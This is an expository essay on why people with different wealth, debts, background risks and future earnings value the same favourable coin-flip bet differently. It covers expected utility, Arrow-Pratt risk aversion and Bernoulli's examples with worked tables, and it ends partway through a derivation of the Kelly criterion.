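# How personal stakes shape judgements of risk: why people with little or much to lose value the same bet differently

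## What does it mean for two people to face the same bet?

Two people can know the same odds and the same sums, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to take a bet, because losing would hurt one more than the other. This is one of the oldest problems in decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Economists developed most of the theory on this problem, and psychologists have tested it in experiments. Behavioural ecologists, who study how an animal's surroundings shape what it does, found a version of the problem in animals that forage when food is short.

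Four people in very different financial positions can each bet on a fair coin toss, winning 12,000 or losing 10,000 in any currency.

| Owns before the flip | Owns after a win | Owns after a loss | Loss as a share of what the person owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 18,000 | −4,000 | 167% |
| 20,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 112,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,012,000 | 990,000 | 1% |

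The expected value of a bet is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Here it is half of 12,000 minus half of 10,000, or +1,000, in every row. If only expected value mattered, all four people should accept, and declining would be an arithmetic mistake. Few of us would say that the owner of 20,000 is making a mistake by refusing to risk half of everything on one flip. The owner of 6,000 cannot pay if she loses, so it isn't even clear what the bet amounts to for her. The complaint that the expected-value rule ignores who is betting goes back at least to 1738, when the Latin original of Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954) appeared. We then have to ask what else the calculation should include, and whether including it would make every answer arbitrary.

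### Utility, certainty equivalents and the shape of a curve

The standard approach uses a utility function, a curve that gives the value a person attaches to each level of wealth. An economist can then describe her choices as maximising her average utility. Suppose a woman with no other money faces a smaller flip, which pays 100 or nothing, and her utility is the square root of what she owns. Owning nothing has a utility of 0 and owning 100 has a utility of 10. The expected utility of the flip is the average of these utilities, weighted by probability, which is 5.

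A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so 25 is her certainty equivalent for the flip, the sure amount she finds as good as the bet. The flip has an expected value of 50, so her risk premium is 25, the amount of expected value she would give up to avoid the uncertainty.

Her curve is concave, so it flattens as wealth rises. The first 25 brings her 5 units of utility, and the next 75 brings only 5 more. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it makes her refuse any fair bet, meaning one with an expected value of zero. A convex curve steepens as wealth rises. If her utility were the square of her wealth divided by 1,000, then 100 would still have a utility of 10 and the flip would still have an expected utility of 5, but her certainty equivalent would be about 71. Her risk premium would be about −21, so she would pay more than the flip's expected value to take it. A curve can also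 be concave in some places and convex in others, and Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that a person may avoid risk over some ranges of wealth and seek it over others.

The numbers on such a curve come from choices. The procedure is usually named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set it out in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the chance of Cardiff raised until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The ends of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and every choice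 would stay the same.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a scale of this kind exists for any person whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions of consistency. For example, she cannot prefer lottery A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a mix of A and some third lottery to a mix of B and that lottery in the same proportion. Many people violate this last condition. According to Stefánsson, the dominant view among economists is that the theory still describes how people should choose, even if predicting what they do choose may require something else.

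Expected utility theory treats a bet with an expected utility of 5 and a sure thing with a utility of 5 as equally good. It therefore has no separate term for disliking risk, and represents all of a person's caution by the bend in their utility curve.

### Four reasons for two answers

Suppose the owner of 1,000,000 accepts the original flip and the owner of 20,000 declines. They may have the same utility function and differ only in wealth. If so, each would make the other's choice if they swapped wealth.

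Two people may also value the same bet differently because they have different utility curves. Some people care more about money than others, or dislike gambling more, and they would still differ in this way if they swapped fortunes. Bernoulli granted that one ducat means more to some men than many ducats mean to others who are poorer, but he set this aside to follow one individual through different levels of wealth. Researchers who compare actual rich and poor people can't ignore these differences so easily, because a taste for risk may have helped make some of them rich and some of them poor.

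The same loss may also affect them differently. Suppose two people each own 20,000, but one must pay 15,000 in rent arrears by the end of the month. Losing the bet leaves both with 10,000, which is a setback for the first person but gets the second evicted. They differ in exposure, which is how much of what a person depends on would suffer from a bad outcome, counting debts, commitments and other risks as well as wealth. Sometimes part of the loss falls on someone else. If the owner of 6,000 would go bankrupt after losing and never repay the missing 4,000, she stands to win 12,000 or lose only 6,000, so the bet's expected value to her is +3,000. Her creditor, who never agreed to the bet, has an expected loss of 2,000.

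People also don't always believe the same odds, especially when the bet is on a new restaurant or a medical treatment rather than a fair coin. Someone who puts the chance of winning at 40%, below the break-even point of about 45.5%, faces an expected value of −1,200 and can refuse without being cautious at all. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers bets without agreed probabilities. It separates beliefs from desires partly by assuming that the size of a prize does not change which event a person thinks more likely. Whether people actually meet that assumption is an empirical question.

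Any of these explanations, or a mixture of them, could account for a person's decision to accept or refuse the bet. To separate them, a researcher has to vary one thing at a time, for instance by following the same household before and after it gains money, fixing the odds with a coin or a die, or collecting the stake in advance.

A decision theorist might object that the tenant in arrears and her neighbour never faced the same bet. On a common view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, the description of an outcome should include everything that matters to the person choosing. "10,000 left and the rent paid" is then a different outcome from "10,000 left and no home", so it is no surprise that people facing different outcomes choose differently. But a detailed enough description can make any choice look consistent, and then the theory rules nothing out. Some philosophers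 respond by limiting which differences may count. Others accept this and treat expected utility as a way of organising what a person wants and believes, without using it to judge whether their choices are rational. For the question of personal stakes, it seems simpler to let "the same bet" mean an offer of the same sums at the same probabilities, and then to explain how those sums affect each person.

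### Choosing a bet and enjoying the money

Economists and philosophers have used "utility" in two senses. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it to measure pleasure or happiness, while most decision theorists today use it to measure preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. A utility function inferred from choices under risk represents utility in the second sense. It summarises which bets a person takes and does not necessarily measure how satisfied the money makes her.

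So "money matters less to the rich" and "the rich accept larger bets" are different claims. The first is about satisfaction, or how much an extra 1,000 improves a rich person's life. The second is about behaviour, and an observer could settle it from signed contracts without knowing what anybody feels.

Two people with the same amount of money can value a bet differently even when they agree on how much each gain is worth to them. Stefánsson describes a pair who both say that going from £50 to £100 is worth as much to them as going from nothing to £50. One gladly takes an even chance of winning or losing £100. The other refuses, and the only explanation they offer is that one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Economists have traditionally replied that utility only summarises choices, so the cautious one need only behave as if she were maximising her average utility on a concave curve.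 This reply works for prediction but less well for explanation or advice, because a curve that only summarises her choices cannot be the reason for them or guide her next choice.

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, show how to separate the value a person places on money from their attitude to risk within expected utility theory. They measure the value of money against a second good. The value of this good adds to the value of money, and having more of it never changes which money bets a person prefers. The amount of the good that a person finds as valuable as each sum of money, with no risk involved, gives a curve *f* for the value of money. The utility function that governs bets is then a function *g* applied to *f*. Given the two conditions on the second good, *g* must be a straight line or an exponential curve of the form (1 − e^(−αx))/α, where α is positive for someone who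 dislikes risk as such and negative for someone who likes it.

In an example with the same flip, which pays 100 or nothing, Ben's α is 0.01 and Dev's is −0.2.

| Person | Value of money without risk | Attitude to risk as such | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Every unit counts the same | Neutral | 50 |
| Ben | Every unit counts the same | Dislikes it | 38 |
| Cora | Falls off (square root) | Neutral | 25 |
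| Dev | Falls off (square root) | Likes it | 51 |

Cora and Dev value every sure sum identically, yet Cora would sell the flip for 26 and Dev would not sell it for 50. Ben is more cautious than Dev, even though extra money never matters less to Ben. Ranking these four people by their bets would therefore give the wrong order for how quickly money stops mattering to them. The yardstick is a thought experiment, and a real good that fits it may be hard to find. For a firm, Alaoui and Penta suggest, the yardstick is the dollar. A company can value each dollar of profit equally and still buy insurance.

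To see how far the two curves differ in real people, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, measured both in 47 French economics students. To get the curve from choices, they found the sum that made a one-in-three chance of winning it, with 1,000 francs otherwise, as attractive as a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs, with 2,000 otherwise. That sum replaced the 5,000 francs in the next round, and six rounds produced six steps of equal utility. To get the curve from feeling, they asked, without bets, which further sum would be as much of an improvement as the first step. The two curves did not differ significantly between 5,000 and roughly 26,000 francs.

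The researchers also asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents of bets with a two-thirds chance of the larger prize. When they analysed those answers with plain expected utility theory, they got a significantly different curve, one that bent too sharply. The gap closed once they assumed, based on earlier experiments, that people weigh a two-thirds chance as if it were about 51%. So some of the apparent decline in the value of extra money may come from people discounting good odds. The evidence is modest because the sums were hypothetical, a null result from 47 people leaves room for real differences, and another method that Abdellaoui and colleagues tried disagreed with the others even after the correction. Still, it suggests that felt value guides choices under risk, and that bets are a poor way to measure it without correcting for how people weigh probabilities.

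### Why this matters for comparing people

The holiday scale had arbitrary ends, and each person's scale has its own arbitrary ends. Suppose two travellers rank the three cities the same way and both accept Bangkok in place of a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. One might long to visit Cardiff, while the other might dislike all three cities and merely dislike Cardiff least. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they could differ in this way even if they agreed about every possible lottery. Their choices therefore don't show who would gain more from the trip.

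Economists have disagreed for decades about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people's utilities can be compared and added up to judge what is best for a society. Even if utilities can be compared, the result depends on which utility curve is used for each person. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2025) treats utility as a hybrid of a person's welfare and her attitude to risks in that welfare. He argues that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes a society neutral towards such risks, and so overrides the attitudes of the people in it.

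None of this prevents us from explaining bets, because saying that the owner of 20,000 would accept the flip if she had a million compares her only with herself, on her own scale. The claim that moving 1,000 from the millionaire to her would add more satisfaction than it removes, however, compares two people. That claim is very plausible, but their answers to the coin flip cannot establish it. It has to rest on how people live at each level of wealth, or on a judgement that people are much alike.

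## Why does losing the same sum cost a poorer person more?

Bernoulli imagines a very poor man who has a lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, for an expected value of 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, but that a rich man would be ill-advised to refuse to buy it at that price. He explained that a thing's price is the same for everyone, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person valuing it, so a gain of 1,000 ducats means more to a pauper than to a rich man.

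To calculate how much more a gain matters to a poorer person, Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so a ducat adds half as much when she has 200 ducats as when she has 100. To justify this, he compared a man whose fortune of 100,000 ducats brings in 5,000 a year with a man whose fortune of 100,000 half-ducats brings in 5,000 half-ducats a year. He found it "quite clear" that a ducat means as much to the first man as a half-ducat does to the second, so a whole ducat must give the second man twice the utility. That equivalence would be obvious if the second man also paid half as much for everything, since only the coins would differ. But if both men pay the same prices, the second can buy only half as much, and Bernoulli has assumed what he set out to show.

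Under the hypothesis, a small gain dw adds b × dw/w of utility for a person who owns w, where b is a positive constant. Adding up these small steps gives a logarithm, u(w) = b ln w. Equal percentage changes in wealth then change utility equally, so going from 20,000 to 10,000 reduces utility by as much as going from 2,000,000 to 1,000,000. For a bet with two equally likely outcomes, the certainty equivalent is the square root of the product of the two possible levels of final wealth, minus the person's starting wealth.

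If the poor man owns 100 ducats, the ticket is worth √(100 × 20,100) − 100 to him, or about 1,318 ducats, so 9,000 is a very good offer. Under the same rule, a ticket holder with less than 40,500 ducats should sell for 9,000, and a buyer should own at least 49,500 before paying that price.

### Insurance, and a game with no fair price

Bernoulli's insurance example works in the same way. Caius, a merchant in Petersburg, has bought goods in Amsterdam that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they arrive. Five ships in a hundred sink on this route, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Caius finds this outrageous. Whether he should pay anyway depends on x, the rest of his wealth. With insurance he has x + 9,200 for certain. Without it he has x + 10,000 with a probability of 95% and x with a probability of 5%. The two are equally good when

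(x + 10,000)¹⁹ × x = (x + 9,200)²⁰,

which gives x of about 5,043 rubles. If Caius has less than this he should insure, and if he has more he should carry the risk himself.

The insurer gains 800 rubles if the ship arrives and loses 9,200 if it sinks. He should offer the insurance only if he has at least about 14,243 rubles. This is 9,200 more than the merchant's threshold of 5,043, because the two men's equations are the same except that the insurer's wealth is shifted by 9,200. A merchant with 3,000 rubles and an insurer with 50,000 therefore both gain from the contract, even though it transfers an average of 300 rubles from the poorer man to the richer. If the price drops to 600 rubles, the merchant's threshold rises to 20,478 and the insurer's to 29,878. Nobody, however rich, should offer the insurance for less than 500 rubles.

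Bernoulli got the problem from his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible throw adds half a ducat to the expected value, and there is no last throw, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth 2 ducats to a person who owns nothing, about 3 to one who owns ten, about 4 to one who owns a hundred, and about 6 to one who owns a thousand.

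The logarithm is not the only function that solves the puzzle. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had solved it in 1728 with a square root, which gave a price just under 3 ducats. The infinity also returns if the prizes grow fast enough. *Risk Aversion* (2009), a set of Princeton University lecture notes, shows this for the logarithm and concludes that, within the theory, only a utility function with an upper limit is sure to avoid it. The logarithm can also be defended as a rule for making a fortune grow over many bets, which does not depend on how much anyone values money.

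Nicolas accepted his cousin's solution for a man weighing his own prospects, but he thought the case was different for a judge who has to value someone else's prospects fairly. His reservation is reasonable, since Bernoulli's rule gives the same prospect a different value for each owner and provides no way to choose which value a court should use.

### Solving the coin flip

The table shows who should accept the flip that wins 12,000 or loses 10,000, under logarithmic utility and under a more cautious curve, u(w) = −1/w. The last column uses another of Bernoulli's formulas to give the most a person should stake for an even chance of winning 12,000. Under logarithmic utility, this is w × g/(w + g), where w is the person's wealth and g is the possible gain.

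| Owns before the flip | Certainty equivalent, u = ln w | Certainty equivalent, u = −1/w | Largest acceptable stake, u = ln w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | undefined | undefined | 4,000 |
| 20,000 | −2,111 | −4,762 | 7,500 |
| 60,000 | 0 | −984 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | +399 | −198 | 10,714 |
| 120,000 | +499 | 0 | 10,909 |
| 1,000,000 | +940 | +879 | 11,858 |

A certainty equivalent of −2,111 means that the owner of 20,000, if already committed to the flip, would pay up to 2,111 to get out of it. With logarithmic utility, a person accepts the flip only if she owns more than 60,000, the value of w at which (w + 12,000)(w − 10,000) equals w². With the more cautious curve, the threshold is 120,000, so two people who each own 100,000 can make opposite choices if their utility curves differ.

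Being poorer makes both the loss and the win matter more, but the poorer person refuses the bet because the loss grows by a larger factor. Take one person with logarithmic utility. If she owns 20,000, losing 10,000 lowers her utility by 0.69 and winning 12,000 raises it by 0.47. If she owns 1,000,000, the loss lowers it by 0.0101 and the win raises it by 0.0119. The loss therefore matters about 69 times as much when she is poorer, and the win about 39 times as much. If both had grown 69-fold, she would give the same answer at both levels of wealth, since the unit of utility is arbitrary.

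The owner of 6,000 has no certainty equivalent because a loss would leave her with −4,000, and negative numbers have no logarithm. As wealth approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no prize can make up for even a small chance of ending with nothing. Bernoulli concluded that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he could win.

This sounds less extreme given that Bernoulli counted the ability to earn, even by begging, as part of a person's fortune. A beggar who takes in ten ducats a year would hardly give up begging for fifty. If he would give it up only for a hundred, Bernoulli said, he owns a hundred. So if the woman has 6,000 in the bank and her future earnings are worth another 100,000, the flip has a certainty equivalent of +433. She should then take it, provided she can borrow against those earnings to pay if she loses.

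### A measure of caution

Bernoulli's method needs a specific curve, but in the 1960s economists found a measure that works for any smooth curve. John Pratt presented it in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992), which first appeared in 1964. Kenneth Arrow developed the same measure independently and published it in 1965, as Gollier, Hammitt and Treich recount in *Risk and Choice* (2013).

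Suppose a person owns w and faces a small risk X with an average of zero and a variance of σ² (the average of the squared gains and losses). Her risk premium π then satisfies

u(w − π) = the average of u(w + X).

For small risks, a curve is close to a straight line plus a slight bend. The left side is then about u(w) − π × u'(w), where u' is the slope of the curve, or the utility of one more unit of money. The right side is about u(w) + ½σ² × u''(w), where u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. It has no term for the slope because the gains and losses in X average out. Setting the two sides equal gives

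π ≈ ½σ² × (−u''(w)/u'(w)).

The last factor is absolute risk aversion, so the risk premium is about half the variance times this factor. Dividing by u' removes the arbitrary unit of the utility scale. It also matters for poor people in particular because, as Pennacchi points out in *Expected Utility and Risk Aversion*, a poor person whose utility curve bends sharply may still be unwilling to pay much to avoid a risk, since each unit of money is so valuable to her.

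The coin flip is equivalent to a sure gain of 1,000 plus an even chance of winning or losing 11,000. Its variance is 11,000², or 121 million, and half of that is 60.5 million. With logarithmic utility, absolute risk aversion is 1/w, where we set w to the person's wealth plus the sure 1,000.

| Owns before the flip | Approximate risk premium | Exact risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 5,042 | 7,204 |
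| 20,000 | 2,881 | 3,111 |
| 100,000 | 599 | 601 |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 60 |

The approximation becomes less accurate as the possible loss makes up a larger share of a person's wealth. It is very accurate for the two richest people but inaccurate for the owner of 11,000, who could lose nearly everything.

Variance grows with the square of the stake, so doubling a small bet roughly quadruples its risk premium but only doubles its expected value. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, named a related property "size-of-risk aversion", meaning a willingness to pay a higher percentage above the expected loss to insure against bigger risks. Because the risk premium shrinks faster than the expected value as a bet gets smaller, anyone with a smooth utility function should accept a small enough share of any favourable bet. Arrow proved this result, and Matthew Rabin started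 from it in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* to argue that the theory cannot explain caution over modest sums.

Pratt also proved that if one person's absolute risk aversion is higher than another's at every level of wealth, she will pay more to avoid any given risk, whatever its size. The same result applies to one woman before and after an inheritance if we treat her as two people. If her absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, she will pay less to avoid the same risk after the inheritance. Nielsen (1997), in *Monotone Risk Aversion*, gives an equivalent definition of falling absolute risk aversion, which is that a person who accepts a bet at one level of wealth also accepts it at every higher level.

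### Diminishing marginal utility is not enough

Diminishing marginal utility doesn't imply Bernoulli's conclusion that richer people should accept larger bets. Suppose a woman with the exponential utility function u(w) = −e^(−w/20,000), which is concave, is offered a fair coin flip to win 12,000 or lose 10,000. If she owns 220,000 instead of 20,000, the utility she would lose is about 22,000 times smaller. But the utility she would gain shrinks by the same factor, so her decision doesn't change. The certainty equivalent of the flip is about −1,884 whatever she owns, so she would turn it down even as a billionaire.

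The quadratic utility function u(w) = −(k − w)² reverses Bernoulli's result. It is concave up to k, where the person has all the money she could want. If k is 1,050,000, the flip has a certainty equivalent of +941 for the owner of 20,000 and −220 for the owner of 1,000,000, so the poorer person accepts and the richer one refuses. *A Note on the Implications of Quadratic Utility for Portfolio Theory* (1974) reports that Arrow and Pratt had shown that this function always makes people take less risk as they get richer, which contradicts everyday experience. Investment theorists had nevertheless used it widely. Beyond k, extra money lowers utility, and the note cites a calculation by Wippern which implied that investors with this curve would reach that point with returns only 1.3 standard deviations from the average.

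Absolute risk aversion falls only if the utility curve loses its bend fast enough as wealth rises. Pennacchi shows that this requires a positive third derivative, u'''. It must also be large enough that u''' × u' is greater than u'' squared. The exponential function has a positive u''', but the two quantities are equal, so its absolute risk aversion stays constant.

Relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth, applies when the bet grows in proportion to the person's wealth. With some utility curves, a person who gets richer becomes more willing to risk a fixed sum but less willing to risk a fixed share of her wealth, as the last row of this table shows.

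| Utility function | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | A fixed sum, as wealth rises | A fixed share, as wealth rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, −e^(−aw) | a (constant) | aw (rising) | Equally acceptable | Less acceptable |
| Quadratic, −(k − w)² | 1/(k − w) (rising) | w/(k − w) (rising) | Less acceptable | Less acceptable |
| Power, w^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln w if r = 1 | r/w (falling) | r (constant) | More acceptable | Equally acceptable |
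| Logarithm above a floor, ln(w − s) | 1/(w − s) (falling) | w/(w − s) (falling) | More acceptable | More acceptable |
| Logarithm with an addition, ln(w + c) | 1/(w + c) (falling) | w/(w + c) (rising) | More acceptable | Less acceptable |

The curve −1/w from the coin-flip table belongs to the power family, with a relative risk aversion of 2. A person with a curve in this family starts to accept the flip when her wealth reaches roughly 60,000 multiplied by her relative risk aversion. Someone with logarithmic utility who owns 20,000 should accept a third of the flip, winning 4,000 or losing 3,333, because it is the same share of her wealth as the whole flip is for someone who owns 60,000. An investor with constant relative risk aversion keeps the same percentage of her money in shares as she gets richer. If we know only that her absolute risk aversion falls as she gets richer, we can conclude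 that she puts more money into shares, but the percentage may go up or down.

So the argument needs falling absolute risk aversion as a separate premise. Economists believe it mostly because its predictions fit what people do. *Measuring Risk Aversion* (Meyer and Meyer, 2006) reports that, after decades of comparing predictions with observed choices, researchers widely accept that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth and reject the view that it rises, but have not settled how relative risk aversion changes with wealth. Choosing between curves this way is sensible, but it means that the theory describes the greater boldness of the rich and does not derive it from the diminishing value of extra money.

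### One curve for everybody?

We also have to assume that a particular rich man and a particular poor woman have similar utility curves before we can predict that he will accept a bet she refuses. For example, a woman with 20,000 and a relative risk aversion of 0.25 accepts the flip, because its certainty equivalent for her is +230. A millionaire with a relative risk aversion of 20 refuses it, because the certainty equivalent is then about −200.

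Such a wide gap is consistent with published estimates of relative risk aversion, which range from near zero to almost one hundred. However, Meyer and Meyer attribute much of this spread to differences in what researchers measure, such as whether they count a house or future earnings as wealth. After adjusting for these differences, they find that people's attitudes to risk are quite similar.

Suppose a man has logarithmic utility over everything he owns, including future earnings worth 80,000, but a researcher records only his 20,000 in savings. His absolute risk aversion is 1/100,000. The researcher multiplies this by his savings and gets a relative risk aversion of 0.2, when the true figure is 1. If his savings then grow to 1,000,000 while his future earnings stay the same, the researcher's figure rises to about 0.93. The man's attitude to risk hasn't changed, but he now appears more cautious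 about bets of a given share of his wealth. The researcher has in effect fitted the last row of the table, with c equal to 80,000.

A good argument for the premise of concavity is that people tend to spend their first money on what they need most, so each further sum goes to something less urgent. But this assumes that they can spend money a little at a time. Bernoulli's own exception is a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. He will value a gain of 2,000 more than a free man who owns less than he does. He might also reasonably stake all he has on an even chance of doubling it. With 4,000 ducats, he would refuse the same 2,000-ducat bet, because a loss would keep him in prison. Falling absolute risk aversion predicts the opposite. Nielsen proves that a utility function with that property can't have a jump or a kink anywhere if more money is always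 better, and the prisoner's jumps at 4,000 ducats.

Bernoulli set aside cases such as a prisoner who needs a ransom, calling them "exceedingly rare exceptions". But many people need a particular sum by a particular date, for rent arrears, a deposit or an operation. His smooth curve relating wealth to utility may describe them badly too, because falling just short of that sum could matter more than the curve implies.

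## What besides wealth decides how much a failure costs?

The tenant who must pay 15,000 in rent and her neighbour each own 20,000, so a utility function that depends only on wealth implies the same choice about the coin flip for both. But if they lose, the tenant will also lose her home. To measure this difference, we need to know what other risks each of them carries, what they will earn later, which payments they cannot avoid, and how often they will have to bet.

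### Risks a person already carries

Suppose a shopkeeper with logarithmic utility owns 80,000. If her income is steady, she should accept the coin flip that wins 12,000 or loses 10,000, because its certainty equivalent is +250. Now suppose her shop is equally likely to leave her 40,000 richer or 40,000 poorer this year. Economists call this a background risk, because she can't insure against it and it is unrelated to the coin flip. Her average wealth hasn't changed, but the flip's certainty equivalent falls to −255, so she should refuse.

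This is because she has to choose before she knows whether the year will be good or bad. In a good year she will own 120,000, and the flip raises her utility by about 0.004 on average. In a bad year she will own 40,000, and the flip lowers it by about 0.013. The bad year weighs more because an extra unit of money is worth three times as much to her then. She should respond to a small bet like a person with 48,000 and a steady income. To accept the whole flip, she would need about 89,800 on average across the two kinds of year, instead of the 60,000 she would need with a steady income.

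The effect is much larger if the coin and the shop tend to do well or badly together.

| The shopkeeper's income | Certainty equivalent of the flip |
|---|---|
| Steady | +250 |
| Unsteady, with no link to the coin | −255 |
| Unsteady, and she wins the flip only in good years | −5,435 |
| Unsteady, and she wins the flip only in bad years | +5,557 |

An employee who puts her savings into her employer's shares has made a bet that tends to lose just when her job is at risk. A bet that pays out when business is bad is a form of insurance, so a shopkeeper should want it even if its expected value is somewhat negative.

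When two risks are unrelated, diminishing marginal utility doesn't guarantee that one makes a person more cautious about the other. With exponential utility, the shop's uncertain year multiplies the expected utility of accepting and of refusing by the same factor, so it never changes the choice. An unrelated risk can even make a person less cautious. Suppose each unit of money below 50,000 is worth twice as much to a man as each unit above it. If he has exactly 50,000, he refuses the flip, because losing 10,000 hurts more than winning 12,000 helps. If he also faces an unrelated risk of gaining or losing 30,000, he will end up near 80,000 or near 20,000, and the flip can't carry him across the 50,000 line from either. In both cases he values each unit won the same as each unit lost, so he accepts.

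Economists have looked for conditions that rule this out. In 1987 John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser proposed "proper" risk aversion, under which two independent risks that a person would refuse separately are also unattractive together. Kimball (1993), in *Standard Risk Aversion*, found a stronger condition that is easier to check. A person meets it if any risk that becomes less welcome when she is slightly poorer also becomes less welcome when she has to bear another undesirable risk. For someone who prefers more money and has a concave curve, this holds exactly when absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both fall as wealth rises. Absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person want to save. With logarithmic utility, absolute risk aversion is 1/w and absolute prudence is 2/w, so both fall, as they do for every curve in the power family.

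Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, stated the weaker condition that matters most here. People are "risk vulnerable" if an unfair background risk, one that loses money on average, always makes them more averse to any other independent risk. Such people also put less money into risky assets when they have a background risk, a prediction that economists have tested on Italian households. Risk vulnerability is an assumption about people's tastes that expected utility theory does not require, so the man with the line at 50,000 is also consistent.

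### Future earnings as a cushion

A 25-year-old may have nothing in the bank but forty years of pay ahead of her. Suppose she earns 30,000 a year after tax, spends all of it, and can save and borrow without interest. If she loses the flip, she can repay the 10,000 by spending 250 a year less for forty years. If she wins, she can spend 300 a year more. If her utility in each year is the logarithm of what she spends, losing lowers her total utility over the forty years by 0.335 and winning raises it by 0.398, so she should accept. A retired man with 55,000 in savings and no pension should refuse, even though he has far more in the bank than she does, because his savings are below the 60,000 threshold and he has no future pay.

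Now suppose nobody will lend to her. The whole loss has to come out of this year's spending, which falls from 30,000 to 20,000. This counts as a loss of 0.405, while she can still spread a win over forty years for a gain of 0.398. She should now narrowly refuse the bet, although her pay and her attitude to risk haven't changed. This seriously limits Bernoulli's idea that earning power is part of a person's fortune, because lenders are often reluctant to accept future pay as security.

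Someone who loses money may also be able to make up for it by working more. In Bodie, Merton and Samuelson's *Labor Supply Flexibility and Portfolio Choice in a Life-Cycle Model* (1992), people who can adjust their work after seeing how their investments turn out choose riskier investments in the first place. A young worker who loses money can take extra shifts or retire later, giving up some leisure so that she doesn't have to cut her spending as much. This would explain why the young may take greater investment risks than the old, who have less working life left to adjust.

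Future pay also affects how much of their savings people should put into shares. A woman with 50,000 in savings and future earnings worth 200,000, who wants a fifth of her total wealth in shares, would put in 50,000, which is all her savings. If she retires with 250,000 saved, she would still put in 50,000, which is now only a fifth of her savings. This example assumes that her pay is about as safe as a bond. If she works in an industry that rises and falls with the stock market, her future earnings already expose her to much of the same risk, so she should hold fewer shares while she is young.

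### Payments that cannot shrink

Suppose a household has 80,000 to spend over a period, half on housing and half on everything else. If it could cut both halves freely, it would value the flip as the shopkeeper with a steady income does, with a certainty equivalent of +250. But if 40,000 has to go to the mortgage, a loss of 10,000 is an eighth of the whole budget and a quarter of the money left for food, clothes and other spending. The flip's certainty equivalent falls to −503. The mortgage doubles the household's absolute risk aversion, from 1/80,000 to 1/40,000, and the household should accept the flip only if it has at least 60,000 left after paying for housing.

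In *Consumption Commitments and Asset Prices*, Chetty and Szeidl (2004) modelled people who consume one good they can adjust freely and another, a commitment, that they can adjust only at a cost. In the model, investors with commitments behave as if they were more risk averse and hold fewer risky assets. This may help explain a long-standing puzzle in finance: shares have earned so much more than safe assets that investors would have to be implausibly cautious not to buy more of them. Chetty and Szeidl's calculations suggest that commitments can make investors that cautious. They also tested the model's main prediction and found that larger housing commitments lead people to choose safer portfolios.

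The option to sell the house considerably changes the household's attitude to large losses. Suppose moving costs 5,000 and lets the household divide its remaining money equally again. It should stay if it loses less than about 23,300 and move if it loses more. Just below that threshold, each further loss comes entirely out of spending on food and clothes, while above it half comes out of spending on housing. The household should therefore prefer an even chance of losing 18,000 or 28,000 to a certain loss of 23,000, although it refuses the much more favourable coin flip.

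Postlewaite, Samuelson and Silverman similarly conclude in *Consumption, Commitments and Preferences for Risk* that commitments give people who would otherwise be indifferent to risk a reason to insure some risks and bunch the rest together. For example, workers may prefer a steady wage with a small chance of losing their job to a wage that moves up and down. If they would have to give up their house in some circumstances, they are better off when those circumstances are rare.

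### The same bet many times

So far each person has faced the flip once. If she faces many such bets, a loss also reduces what she can stake on the next one. John Kelly of Bell Labs studied this problem in 1956, using the example of a gambler with private information about horse races. As Peters recounts in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Kelly avoided utility functions because he found them too general to help.

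His rule is easy to derive for our coin. Suppose a woman stakes a fraction f of her wealth on each flip. A win pays 1.2 times the stake, so it multiplies her wealth by 1 + 1.2f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run, about half the flips are wins. One win and one loss together multiply her wealth by

(1 + 1.2f)(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f − 1.2f².

This is largest when f is one twelfth. It falls to 1 when f is one sixth, and if f is any larger, her wealth shrinks in the long run, even though every flip has a positive expected value. For any bet that either loses the stake or pays b times the stake, the best fraction is p − q/b, where p is the chance of winning and q is the chance of losing.

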